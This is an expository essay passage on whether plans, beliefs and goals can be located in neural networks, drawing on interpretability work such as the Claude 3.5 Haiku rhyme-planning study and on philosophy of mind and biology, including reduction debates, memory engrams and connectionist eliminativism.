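# Locating the Circuits behind Plans, Goals, Beliefs and Intentions in Neural Networks

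## What would it mean to find a plan, a goal or a belief inside a neural network?

People explain each other's behaviour in terms of beliefs, goals, plans and intentions, and they do the same with AI systems. Someone watching a chess program might say that it wants to save its queen. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a system's behaviour by the numbers computed inside its neural network and how some of those numbers cause others. Finding a belief or a plan inside a network would mean identifying the states and processes that function as one.

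*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model writes one word at a time, so it could have produced this line in two ways. It might have written as far as "starving" with no ending prepared, then settled on a word that fitted both the rhyme and the meaning. Or something inside it might have stood for "rabbit" before the line began, and steered the line towards that word. The text would be the same either way, so the couplet can't show which happened. Any difference would be in the model's computation, and knowing where to look for it requires understanding how the model produces a word.

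### From tokens to activations

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and adds information about the token's position in the text. Each position has its own residual stream, and this list is the stream's starting state. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the stream to a memory that the rest of the network can read from and write to.

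The stream passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads carry information between positions. At each token, a head gives more weight to some earlier tokens than to others and copies information from those. In the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", one well-studied kind of head matches the second "cat" to the first, picks up the word that followed the first, and raises the probability of "sat". The other part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the stream, which keeps a running sum of the layers' contributions. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and begins again.

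The network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. Its weights are learned in training and determine how each layer transforms the values it receives. In ordinary use, the weights stay the same from one input to the next.

The places to search in the couplet are the streams at the last word of the first line, at the line break, and at each word of the second line. Each stream has a state at every layer. If the stream at the line break already carried a representation of "rabbit", attention heads at "like" or "starving" could retrieve it from there.

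### Features and circuits

A model's residual stream is harder to interpret than to locate. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) estimates that the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, contains more than 10,000 numbers per token. Few of these numbers mean anything on their own. A single neuron typically contributes to several unrelated tasks, and a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns, though this causes some interference. Researchers call this way of storing concepts superposition.

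So researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of activation that each respond to one recognisable thing. They usually find them by training a second network. One kind, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the stream as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. For Claude 3 Sonnet the longest such list had 34 million entries, of which about 100 were active at a time. One entry became active on passages and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it imitates an MLP by taking the same input and predicting the MLP's output. Researchers can then trace how features at one layer act on features at the next.

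These tools have limits. Chalmers reports that just under half of the 34 million entries seemed interpretable, and that Claude itself did the interpreting. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion of a feature is still fuzzy.

A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together produce some behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues traced one for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and put in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They traced the circuit using an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on a single input. They estimate that such graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of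 the prompts they tried, so failing to find a circuit this way is weak evidence that none exists.

### What beliefs, goals, intentions and plans do

Searching for a belief or a goal in a network also requires a description of what to look for. Philosophers group belief, desire and intention together as propositional attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A is an attitude and P is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. For example, Ahmed might hope that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else doubts or fears that it does. According to functionalism, a widely held view, a state's typical causes and effects determine which attitude it is. An attitude defined this way need not consist of neurons. The encyclopedia compares this to a hard drive, which can be plastic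 or steel and can use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as it does the right things for the computer.

*Belief* is the attitude of taking something to be true. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one in it. Beliefs typically come from evidence. People take their beliefs as given when they reason, and those beliefs dispose them to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the beliefs were true.

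*Desire* is the nearest everyday word for what AI researchers call a goal. The most common theory defines desire by action. In its standard form, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Janet, who wants a mango, is disposed to go to the fridge, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on where she thinks mangoes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains why the definition mentions belief. If desiring something only meant being disposed to act so as to bring it about, a woman who tends to stutter would desire to stutter. Even the standard definition has counterexamples. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may serve that way because of that belief, without wanting to lose the point.

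The action-based theory of desire requires no feelings, so one can at least try to apply it to a machine. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to things seeming good, to attention or to learning, and the choice of theory affects whether a network counts as having desires. On the learning-based theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. A model whose weights no longer change would then seem to have no desires, however purposeful its behaviour. Chalmers avoids part of the dispute by using a looser family of "generalized" attitudes that do not presuppose a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal that it be at 70.

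Belief also differs from desire in that someone who believes something false has made a mistake, but someone whose desire goes unfulfilled has not.

An *intention* involves commitment as well as desire. A diner may want the chocolate cake more than anything else on the menu and still not have decided to order it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions control conduct, that people tend to keep them without reconsidering, and that people reason about how to carry them out. For Bratman, a *plan* is the content of an intention, and it is usually partial. Someone who intends to spend May in Lisbon may not have chosen a flight yet, but the intention leads her to look for one and to turn down a job that starts in mid-May. A belief that an action would lead to a result, together with a desire for that result and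 no stronger desire against it, typically causes an intention to perform the action.

### Why an active concept is not yet a belief or a goal

Most features represent concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Texas or rabbits. Chalmers argues that getting from an active concept to an attitude, such as a belief or a goal, takes two more steps. First, concepts have to combine into a proposition. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and a list of active features would look much the same in either case. Second, the system must have some attitude to the proposition. An AI system that represents a war breaking out may believe that the war has started, have it as a goal, or be supposing it for the sake of argument, and a safety researcher would very much want to know which.

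The couplet raises the same difficulty on a small scale. Suppose a feature for "rabbit" is active at the line break. This fits a plan to end the line on "rabbit", but it fits equally well with an association between carrots and the animals that eat them, or a note that "rabbit" would be too obvious a rhyme. The feature's label would be the same in each case, so we can distinguish them, if at all, only by what the feature goes on to cause.

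Chalmers also applies the old distinction between occurrent and dispositional attitudes to neural networks. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dispositional, because it remains available even when they are asleep and not using it. A judgement that someone is actively making is occurrent. Chalmers suggests that a network's activations would encode occurrent attitudes and its weights would encode dispositional ones.

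This affects where a search can succeed. A model working through a soup recipe may still have information about Paris even if its activations show no trace of it. But whatever is specific to a plan for the second line of a particular poem has to be in the activations, because the weights do not change between the first line and the second. The weights hold at most a general readiness to form such plans. A complete record of a system's attitudes over time, which Chalmers calls a thought log, would have to account for both kinds of attitude.

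### Planning forwards and backwards

Researchers have proposed definitions of planning that are precise enough to test. For example, someone telling a joke has the punchline in mind from the start. Forward planning means that having it in mind causes her to deliver it at the end. Backward planning means that it also shapes the words leading up to it, as when she puts a parrot in the opening sentence because the punchline needs one.

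Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require both. Given an input of *n* tokens, a model plans for a word or concept *t* only if it has an internal representation of *t* that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output *t* at some position *n* + *k*, with *k* greater than 1, so that *t* is not simply the next token.
- **Backward planning:** the representation causes the model to output a context that licenses *t*, that is, one in which *t* properly fits.

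Their simplest case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a capable model continues with "an accountant". The article comes first, but its form depends on the noun, since "bookkeeper" would need "a". If a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an", the model has worked back from the noun to the article.

The backward condition excludes cases that only look like planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model will write "is" and then "Austin". It may well already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. Such a representation would satisfy the forward condition but probably fail the backward one, because the model would have written "is" next whichever city was the capital.

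*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also has a two-part definition, but a slightly different one. A feature must encode a future token, meaning that the token is among those the feature most directly promotes, and subtracting the feature from the residual stream must change the next token and at least one other before the future one. This definition is easier to check automatically, but it is looser, because the intervening words only have to change and need not have been chosen to suit the future token. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) defines latent planning even more broadly, as internal representations of future outputs that causally shape what the model generates. All three definitions concern hidden activations, and none covers the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

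### Present, used, and playing the role

Reports of plans and beliefs in networks often run together three claims of increasing strength.

The weakest claim is that the information is present. Researchers usually support it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact off the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations vary with the fact, as many other things do. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system being involved. Millière and Buckner imagine throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Future words are especially easy to recover without any planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs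 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, though the task requires no plan.

A stronger claim is that the network uses the information. Evidence for this has to come from intervention, which means altering the activations and seeing whether behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. Chalmers describes information as a matter of what lies upstream of a state, and use as a matter of what lies downstream. Many philosophers think that a state must both carry information and be used before it represents anything. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding adds a third requirement, that the state be able to misrepresent things and so lead the network into error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this requirement. It also objects to Harding's view that a network has a representation only relative to a task, because a representation should help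 explain what the network does across a range of tasks.

The strongest claim is that the state plays the role of a particular attitude. Showing that the network uses the state does not establish this. For example, a network that used a representation of "rabbit" at the line break only to choose the last word, and not the words in between, would not be planning backward. The definitions of belief and desire suggest similar tests. A state that functions as a belief should lead to different actions when the system's goals change, as Sydney's belief about the fridge would if she were trying to avoid beer. A goal should lead to different actions when the system's beliefs change, as Janet's does when she learns that the shop is shut. Altering one state and observing one effect on one kind of prompt is not enough to distinguish these roles.

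Meeting both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions would not make a state an intention in Bratman's sense. The state would control what the model writes and guide the choice of steps towards an end. But the conditions don't require it to persist when the context gives the model a reason to drop it, or to exclude conflicting plans. A representation of "rabbit", for example, could meet both conditions and still disappear after a small change in the context.

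## Why look for the physical basis of a concept without expecting to reduce it?

Suppose researchers found activations in Claude 3.5 Haiku that met both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning the word "rabbit". They would have found the plan's physical basis, meaning the lower-level states and processes that, in that model, play the role the word "plan" describes. They still wouldn't know what plans are in general, because a human poet can plan a rhyme without having a residual stream, and another language model might plan the same rhyme with quite different activations.

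Looking for plans and beliefs inside a network can be worthwhile even if psychology can never be reduced to a lower-level science. A reduction would explain plans in general in the terms of that science, and many philosophers think no reduction of psychology will ever succeed. Finding a concept's basis in one system is much less demanding, and biologists have benefited from doing it with concepts they never neatly reduced.

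### What a reduction would require

The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the standard account of reduction in 1961. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics*, he required that the laws of the higher-level theory follow logically from those of the lower-level theory, and that the terms of the two theories be connected. For example, "temperature" belongs to thermodynamics and "mean kinetic energy" to the theory of moving molecules, so deriving the laws of thermodynamics from the molecular theory requires a statement linking the two terms, which philosophers call a bridge law.

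Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, spells out what this means for a single law. Suppose psychology contains a law that anything in state S1 goes on to state S2. Reducing it takes three more laws:

- Something is in psychological state S1 if and only if it is in physical state P1.
- Something is in psychological state S2 if and only if it is in physical state P2.
- Anything in P1 goes on to P2.

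P1 and P2 must also be kinds that physics itself uses in its laws.

Fodor doubts that bridge laws like the first two exist for most sciences above physics. His main example is Gresham's law in economics, often put as "bad money drives out good". Every exchange of money is a physical event, but some exchanges involve strings of wampum, some dollar bills, and some signing a cheque. A physical description that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or", and the list could always grow, because people could start using something else as money. The laws of physics don't contain such lists. It is a law that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat, but nobody would call it a law that either sunlight on plants or friction produces either carbohydrates or heat.

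Multiple realisability is the idea that different physical states can play the same higher-level role. Hilary Putnam applied it to minds. He pointed out that if one automaton could share an organism's psychology, then vast numbers could, because people can build equivalent automata out of practically anything.

The argument has critics. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* holds that the evidence for multiple realisability is much weaker than Fodor assumed. Sober (1999) accepts that higher-level sciences describe patterns that physics misses, but argues that physics can explain any single event that those sciences can. He considers the higher-level explanation more general and the physical one deeper, and thinks that which is better depends on what one wants from an explanation.

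Even if Fodor is right about bridge laws, we can still look for the physical basis of a concept. He did not dispute that every particular psychological event is some physical event. He also thought that the main point of reduction was to explain the physical mechanisms by which events conform to higher-level laws, and that this could succeed even if the mechanisms differed from case to case. The mechanisms would also explain exceptions to those laws, such as when people sometimes fail to do what they intended for physiological reasons of no interest to psychologists.

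### The argument for searching anyway

The case for looking inside a particular system goes roughly like this:

1. A concept such as "plan" explains some of the system's behaviour.
2. The system's behaviour depends on its inputs and internal states, so if the explanation is correct, something about those states helps to make it correct.
3. Finding out what that is would let researchers change the behaviour deliberately, decide between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well, and correct the concept where it misdescribes the system.
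4. So the search is worthwhile, whether or not the same states play that role anywhere else.

The first premise can be provisional. Someone may suspect that a model planned its rhyme, look for the plan, and conclude that the suspicion was wrong.

The second premise is hard to deny for a neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that a network's properties supervene on low-level mathematical facts about it, which means that the properties cannot differ unless those facts differ. But the premise doesn't imply that a plan has its own component, and its basis might spread across much of the network. Some philosophers, including Daniel Dennett, also doubt that each belief needs an internal state of its own.

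The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which is a prediction about what research will achieve. Genetics and neuroscience provide some evidence for it.

### The gene

In the early twentieth century, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues worked out how fruit flies inherit traits. In one experiment, they crossed red-eyed females with purple-eyed males, and all the offspring had red eyes. They reasoned that each fly carries two copies of the relevant gene, that a fly needs two purple copies to have purple eyes, and that the offspring had inherited one purple copy and one normal copy. They could explain the result without knowing what genes are made of, using only what the philosopher Kenneth Waters calls the difference principle: a difference in a gene causes a difference in a trait when the other genes and the environment are held constant. Morgan said in his Nobel lecture, quoted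 in The Philosophers' Magazine, that geneticists did not agree on whether genes were real, and that this made no difference to their experiments.

Kitcher (1984), in *1953 and All That*, argues that classical genetics was not reduced to molecular biology after James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, although philosophers at first described it that way. Most genes are stretches of DNA, but no molecular description distinguishes the stretches that are genes from those that are not. Genes vary in length, and for any given length there are stretches that are not genes. The signals that start and stop transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA, don't identify genes either, because cells don't transcribe every gene. A biologist could in principle list every gene that has ever existed, but a law would also have to cover genes that might have existed.

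Kitcher adds that a molecular derivation would often explain less. Genes on different pairs of chromosomes pass to offspring independently because chromosomes line up in pairs and then separate, with one of each pair going to each egg or sperm. Anything that paired up and separated this way would produce the same pattern, whatever forces were involved, and tracking every molecule would make that harder to see.

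Even so, Kitcher thinks that molecular biology did a great deal for genetics, and his examples fit the third premise well. Geneticists had assumed that genes can copy themselves, but no molecule they understood could do so. X-rays had produced many mutant genes, so Hermann Muller suggested that mutant genes were damaged molecules, which made their ability to copy themselves even harder to explain. In DNA, each of the two strands serves as a template for a new partner, even when the sequence contains an error. This explanation applied to any stretch of DNA, so nobody had to settle which stretches were genes.

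Molecular biology also corrected the concept of a mutation. Geneticists had identified mutant genes by the abnormal traits they produced, but then found that rearranging neighbouring genes could produce such traits without changing anything inside a gene. Once they could define a mutation as the insertion, deletion or substitution of nucleotides, the units of DNA, they could in principle distinguish mutations from rearrangements. The new definition also covered mutations with no visible effect, which the old method would have missed.

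Researchers could sometimes follow the whole path from gene to trait. In sickle-cell anaemia, one changed nucleotide alters one amino acid in haemoglobin. After releasing their oxygen, the altered molecules join into long fibres that deform the blood cell. Kitcher warns that this example is unusually tidy. More often, a mutation changes the timing of reactions in an embryo's cells, which changes the cells' shape. The cells then touch different neighbours, and this changes which genes switch on. Explaining the trait then means going back and forth between molecules and cells.

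Waters (1990), in *Why the Anti-reductionist Consensus Won't Survive the Case of Classical Mendelian Genetics*, disputes the verdict that reduction failed. Classical geneticists never believed in a simple link between gene and trait, though one argument for that verdict contrasts such a link with the hopelessly complicated path from DNA to eye colour. Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant wrote that red eyes need at least five genes, even though a difference in just one separates red eyes from white. Classical explanations relied on such differences, and molecular geneticists now routinely identify them in DNA. Kitcher's chromosome example also looks weak, because the molecular machinery that pairs and separates chromosomes is remarkably uniform from yeast to humans (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

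Both sides accept that the molecular work advanced genetics, and the argument for searching depends only on that. William Wimsatt, another philosopher of biology, holds that looking for the molecular make-up of higher-level things is often fruitful even when researchers find no identity between the two. The difference principle also suggests a manageable question about a network. Researchers can ask which difference in activations makes a line end on "rabbit" rather than another rhyme, even if they can't say what a plan is in terms of activations.

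Waters notes that Patricia Churchland expects neuroscience to replace today's psychology, and that she compares this to the supposed elimination of the classical gene. On the evidence above, biologists revised the gene more than they eliminated it, but "belief" or "plan" could still be eliminated from explanations of neural networks.

### The memory engram

Memory is a closer parallel to belief than eye colour is. In 1904 the German biologist Richard Semon proposed that each experience leaves a physical trace in the brain, which he called an engram. He defined it by its role, as the philosophers defined belief and desire. *Tissue clearing applications in memory engram research* lists four conditions for an engram: it is a lasting change caused by a specific experience, reactivating it brings the memory back, its content matches what the animal learned, and it can lie dormant until it is reactivated.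 Semon had no way of finding one. Karl Lashley later searched for engrams in the brains of rats and failed to find them. Most attempts to locate them then stopped, according to *Advances in fear memory erasure and its neural mechanisms*.

The search resumed in earnest once neuroscientists could label cells that had recently been active. Very active neurons switch on a gene called *c-fos*. Researchers engineered mice so that these neurons would also make a light-sensitive protein, but only while the mice were off a drug called doxycycline. They took the mice off the drug, gave them electric shocks in a chamber, and then put them back on the drug. The cells that had been active during the shocks would now fire in response to blue light. Later, in a different chamber where the mice had not been shocked, the light made them freeze in fear, as *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode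 the Memory of a Spatial–Temporal Event?* recounts. The review *Engram neurons* reports that this surprised almost everyone in the field, because most had assumed that recall depends on precise patterns of firing that a flash of light could not reproduce. The light produces only partial recall, but many laboratories have replicated the result.

Christine Denny and colleagues ran the opposite test. They used light to silence tagged cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, and this impaired the mice's recall. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes how to create a false memory. Experimenters tagged the cells that were active while a mouse explored a harmless chamber, then reactivated them while shocking the mouse somewhere else. The mouse later feared the harmless chamber.

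Engram research has also helped decide between explanations that behaviour could not distinguish. Mice with a condition resembling early Alzheimer's fail to show a memory they should have. Their brains might not have stored the memory, or might have stored it but be unable to retrieve it. Dheeraj Roy, Autumn Arons and colleagues reactivated the tagged cells directly and the memory returned, which suggests that retrieval had failed. *Optogenetics*, a review of the technique's use in Alzheimer's research, treats this as a critical study.

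Neuroscientists did all this without a bridge law, which would define the memory of a shock as the firing of certain cells in every animal that could have that memory. The cells tagged in one mouse need not match those in the next. Neuroscientists know which experience a set of cells goes with because they chose when to tag the cells, and they couldn't tell from the cells alone. Researchers studying a neural network usually have no such record for a feature, so they have to work out what it stands for from the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes.

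### Levels and mechanisms

People who disagree about what a system is "really" doing may be describing it at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three in 1982, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it does so, including its representations and the steps that transform them. The implementation level covers how a physical device carries out those steps.

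For the carrot couplet, the computational task is to produce a second line that rhymes and makes sense. At the implementation level, computer chips multiply large tables of numbers. We can't tell from either description whether the model chose "rabbit" first or improvised its way there, which is a question about the algorithm. The lowest level of a network is easy to observe, though a brain scientist might expect it to be the hardest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers can measure and alter every number as precisely as they like and still not understand how the network does what it does.

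Millière and Buckner similarly warn that writing out an entire language model as a single mathematical function would be accurate and complete, but useless for explaining why the model behaved as it did in a given context. They want a mechanistic explanation, which identifies a system's parts, what each part does, and how the parts' organisation produces the behaviour.

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza describes how scientists find mechanisms. They break a task into smaller operations and work out which part of the system performs each one. They may then build a model from what they have learned and check whether it behaves like the original system. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI took this approach with InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They traced how edge detectors in early layers feed into detectors for lines and then for curves, and set out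 to build the same algorithm into a new network from scratch.

The philosopher Carl Craver proposed a test, which he calls mutual manipulability, for whether a part of a system belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour. The part belongs if changing what it does can change the behaviour, and changing the behaviour can change what it does. In the case of memory, the heart meets only the first condition. Stopping someone's heart will stop her remembering a list of words, but getting her to remember different words does little to her heart. So the heart is a background condition for memory and not part of its mechanism.

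Engram cells seem to pass the test. Silencing them impairs recall, and Denny's group found that returning mice to a familiar place reactivated more of the tagged cells than a new place did. The second half of the test is weaker than it looks, though, because if the cells' activity is part of recall, nobody can change recall by itself and then watch for an effect on the cells. The experimenters changed the place, which could have affected the cells and the behaviour separately. The same caution applies to a language model. Researchers can suppress a "rabbit" feature and see whether the model writes a different line. They can also change the prompt and see whether the feature disappears, but the feature might only be tracking the prompt.

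Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that once AI systems are complex enough, researchers should study them as biologists study organisms. They discuss CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the image would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers could easily explain the mistake and predict it in new images once they found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of things and to written words.

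Philosophers disagree about whether there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Sparse autoencoders, which extract features from activations, can yield one broad feature or several narrower ones depending on their settings. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think there may be no true features to find, though many researchers treat this variation as a sign that they have not yet found them. Biologists similarly treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in one mechanism or as the product of another, the opening and closing of ion channels, depending on their purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that each network has a single ideal explanation. They call an explanation faithful only so far as its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer.

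A claim about planning does not depend on how the dispute is settled. "The model represented 'rabbit' before it wrote the line" could be true whether the representation counts as one feature or as five. But the stricter view is right that matching the model's output is not enough, because the claim has to be about activations that someone can find and alter. It is a separate question whether several different circuits could pass every test based on finding and altering activations equally well.

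### Davidson, Kim and the danger of a scattered basis

In "Mental Events" (1970), Donald Davidson argued that no strict laws can connect mental events with physical ones. When people attribute beliefs and desires to someone, they try to make the whole set fit together rationally, and they revise it as they learn more. If Sydney takes a beer from the fridge and pours it on the slugs in her garden, an observer who assumed she wanted a drink will reconsider. Physics has nothing corresponding to this demand for rationality, so Davidson thought that no physical criterion for a belief could always match the beliefs people attribute in this way. He also held that mental events cause physical ones and that causes and effects fall under strict laws. Since those laws can't be psychological, he concluded that every mental event is also a physical event, with a physical description that the laws cover.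 He called this position anomalous monism.

Davidson's argument would rule out exceptionless bridge laws, but not the rough generalisations that engram researchers use, such as that shining light on these cells usually makes this mouse freeze. It also implies that a researcher who labels some activations as a model's belief after testing a few prompts has to drop the label if the model's wider behaviour makes no sense on that reading. Evidence from inside the network adds to the evidence from behaviour but cannot replace it.

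Jaegwon Kim's exclusion problem casts doubt on the first premise, that the concept explains anything. Suppose a plan caused the model to write "starving". The activations at that point, together with the weights, were already enough to make that word likely. If the plan is something more than the activations, it seems to have played no part in causing the word, unless the word had two sufficient causes. It would be strange if that happened every time a plan took effect.

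Kim offered a solution, at least for states that we can define by what they do. We define a plan by its causes and effects, then look for what has those causes and effects in a particular system. If certain activations have them, then having the plan is the same thing as having those activations in that system, so the two don't compete as causes. The drawback is that "plan" then refers to one physical property in Claude 3.5 Haiku and another in a poet. That would be a problem for someone who wanted a single science of planning, but the approach suits research on one model.

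A different reply holds that a cause is whatever makes a difference to the effect. Stephen Yablo imagines a pigeon, trained to peck at red things, that pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet was enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at a crimson triangle too, so the triangle's redness explains the peck better than its exact shade does. Similarly, if many slightly different activations would all have led the model to "rabbit", then its having some activation from that group explains the ending better than the exact values do. Researchers can check this by altering the activations slightly and seeing whether the ending stays the same. Kim's defenders can answer that testing a cause normally means changing it while holding everything else fixed, and nobody can change the plan while holding the activations fixed. Researchers have to find the activations first, whichever side is right.

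The more practical worry is that a basis may exist but be too scattered to be useful. Engrams are fairly scattered, as *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed across multiple brain regions* reports, and the *Engram neurons* review notes that activating the cells in several regions together brings stronger recall than activating those in one. Neuroscientists could still work with engrams because tagging picks out cells by their activity, wherever they are. Networks that store concepts in superposition present a similar difficulty, which researchers try to address with sparse features.

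But a plan's physical basis could be so spread out and so mixed up with everything else that no one could alter a single plan without disrupting the rest of what the model does. The second premise would still hold, but the third would fail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge this risk. They use the name "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise, and they say mechanistic interpretability would be intractable without it. Success with one concept in one model is evidence for the conjecture in that case, and weaker evidence for it in other concepts and models.

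Researchers also have to find out case by case how far a discovery carries over to other systems. The machinery that separates chromosomes is much the same in yeast and in people, but genetic dominance, in which one copy of a gene masks the other, has several quite different molecular causes. If researchers find a plan at the line break in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the line break is a sensible place to look in another model. Finding nothing there would not show that the other model doesn't plan, since its plans might be somewhere else.

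## Must a belief or a goal have an internal state of its own?

A search for a plan could also fail because the system has the plan without a separate internal state for it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is possible for plans, beliefs or goals. Representationalists expect an investigator to find a distinct state with the right content and causal role. Interpretationists think a pattern in behaviour can be enough without such a state. Eliminativists argue that if a brain or network stores nothing separately, beliefs as people ordinarily think of them don't exist.

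### Beliefs that come and go one at a time

Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, thought beliefs were structures in the brain, something like sentences in an internal code he called the language of thought. Other representationalists don't require beliefs to be like sentences. The general requirement, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) give it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, is that a system that believes something must have an internal state that represents what it believes and plays the right causal role.

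Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that people already assume something similar in everyday talk about beliefs. They call this propositional modularity, the assumption that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause behaviour and other attitudes. "Functionally discrete" means partly that a person can gain or lose one without the rest changing. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

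It also means that one belief or desire can have an effect while another has none. Suppose Alice wants to send some emails from her office and to talk to her research assistant there. Either desire could take her to the office, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one did. Beliefs work the same way. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is shut for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief is enough for him to infer that the butler is lying, and he may have used only one.

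If propositional modularity holds for a network, researchers should be able to remove one belief without changing the others. They should also be able to find out which of two beliefs the network used on a particular occasion.

### The network that stored nothing separately

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network, Network A, to illustrate how both tests could fail. It had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs", until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also got some new statements right, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales".

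No part of Network A corresponds to "Dogs have fur". Each answer depends on many weights, which also affect many other answers. So Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether the network's information about dogs contributed to its answer about cats. They then trained Network B on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Many weights differed between the two networks, but none of the differences corresponded to the extra statement.

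They concluded that if human memory works like Network A, then beliefs do not exist, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They did not argue that human memory works this way. Paul and Patricia Churchland were more confident that something of the kind was true, and expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs and desires.

The comparison between the two networks is weaker than it looks. Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even when they learn the same things, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from learning the proposition about fish. The argument from Network A alone is better, and critics have tried to answer it in several ways.

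One suggestion is that the belief is the pattern of activation in the hidden units when the network receives the statement, such as 21, 75, 73 and 12 for "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last, whereas a network shows only one pattern at a time. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about it. A critic could say that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But then all the dispositions depend on the same weights, and nothing explains how one could be active while another was idle, as can happen with Clouseau's beliefs.

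Another suggestion is that the network does store statements separately, in a way nobody has noticed. A word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system could still delete that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded in 1990 that finding such a hidden code would seriously undermine their argument, but they saw no reason to expect one.

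The neurons of a language model look about as uninterpretable as Network A's hidden units, but sparse autoencoders have found separable features in them. Lindsey and colleagues changed the model's answer by suppressing the Texas features in the Dallas circuit, which showed that the model used a particular piece of information on that prompt. This is close to the question about Clouseau, but it falls short of finding a belief, because a feature for Texas is not the proposition that Dallas is in Texas.

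Attempts to edit single facts have had mixed results. Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers located activations that were important when a model answered that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. After they altered the model to say "Rome", it also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But such edits seem to work in only one direction, since the model did not name the Eiffel Tower when given a prompt like "Rome has a tower called".

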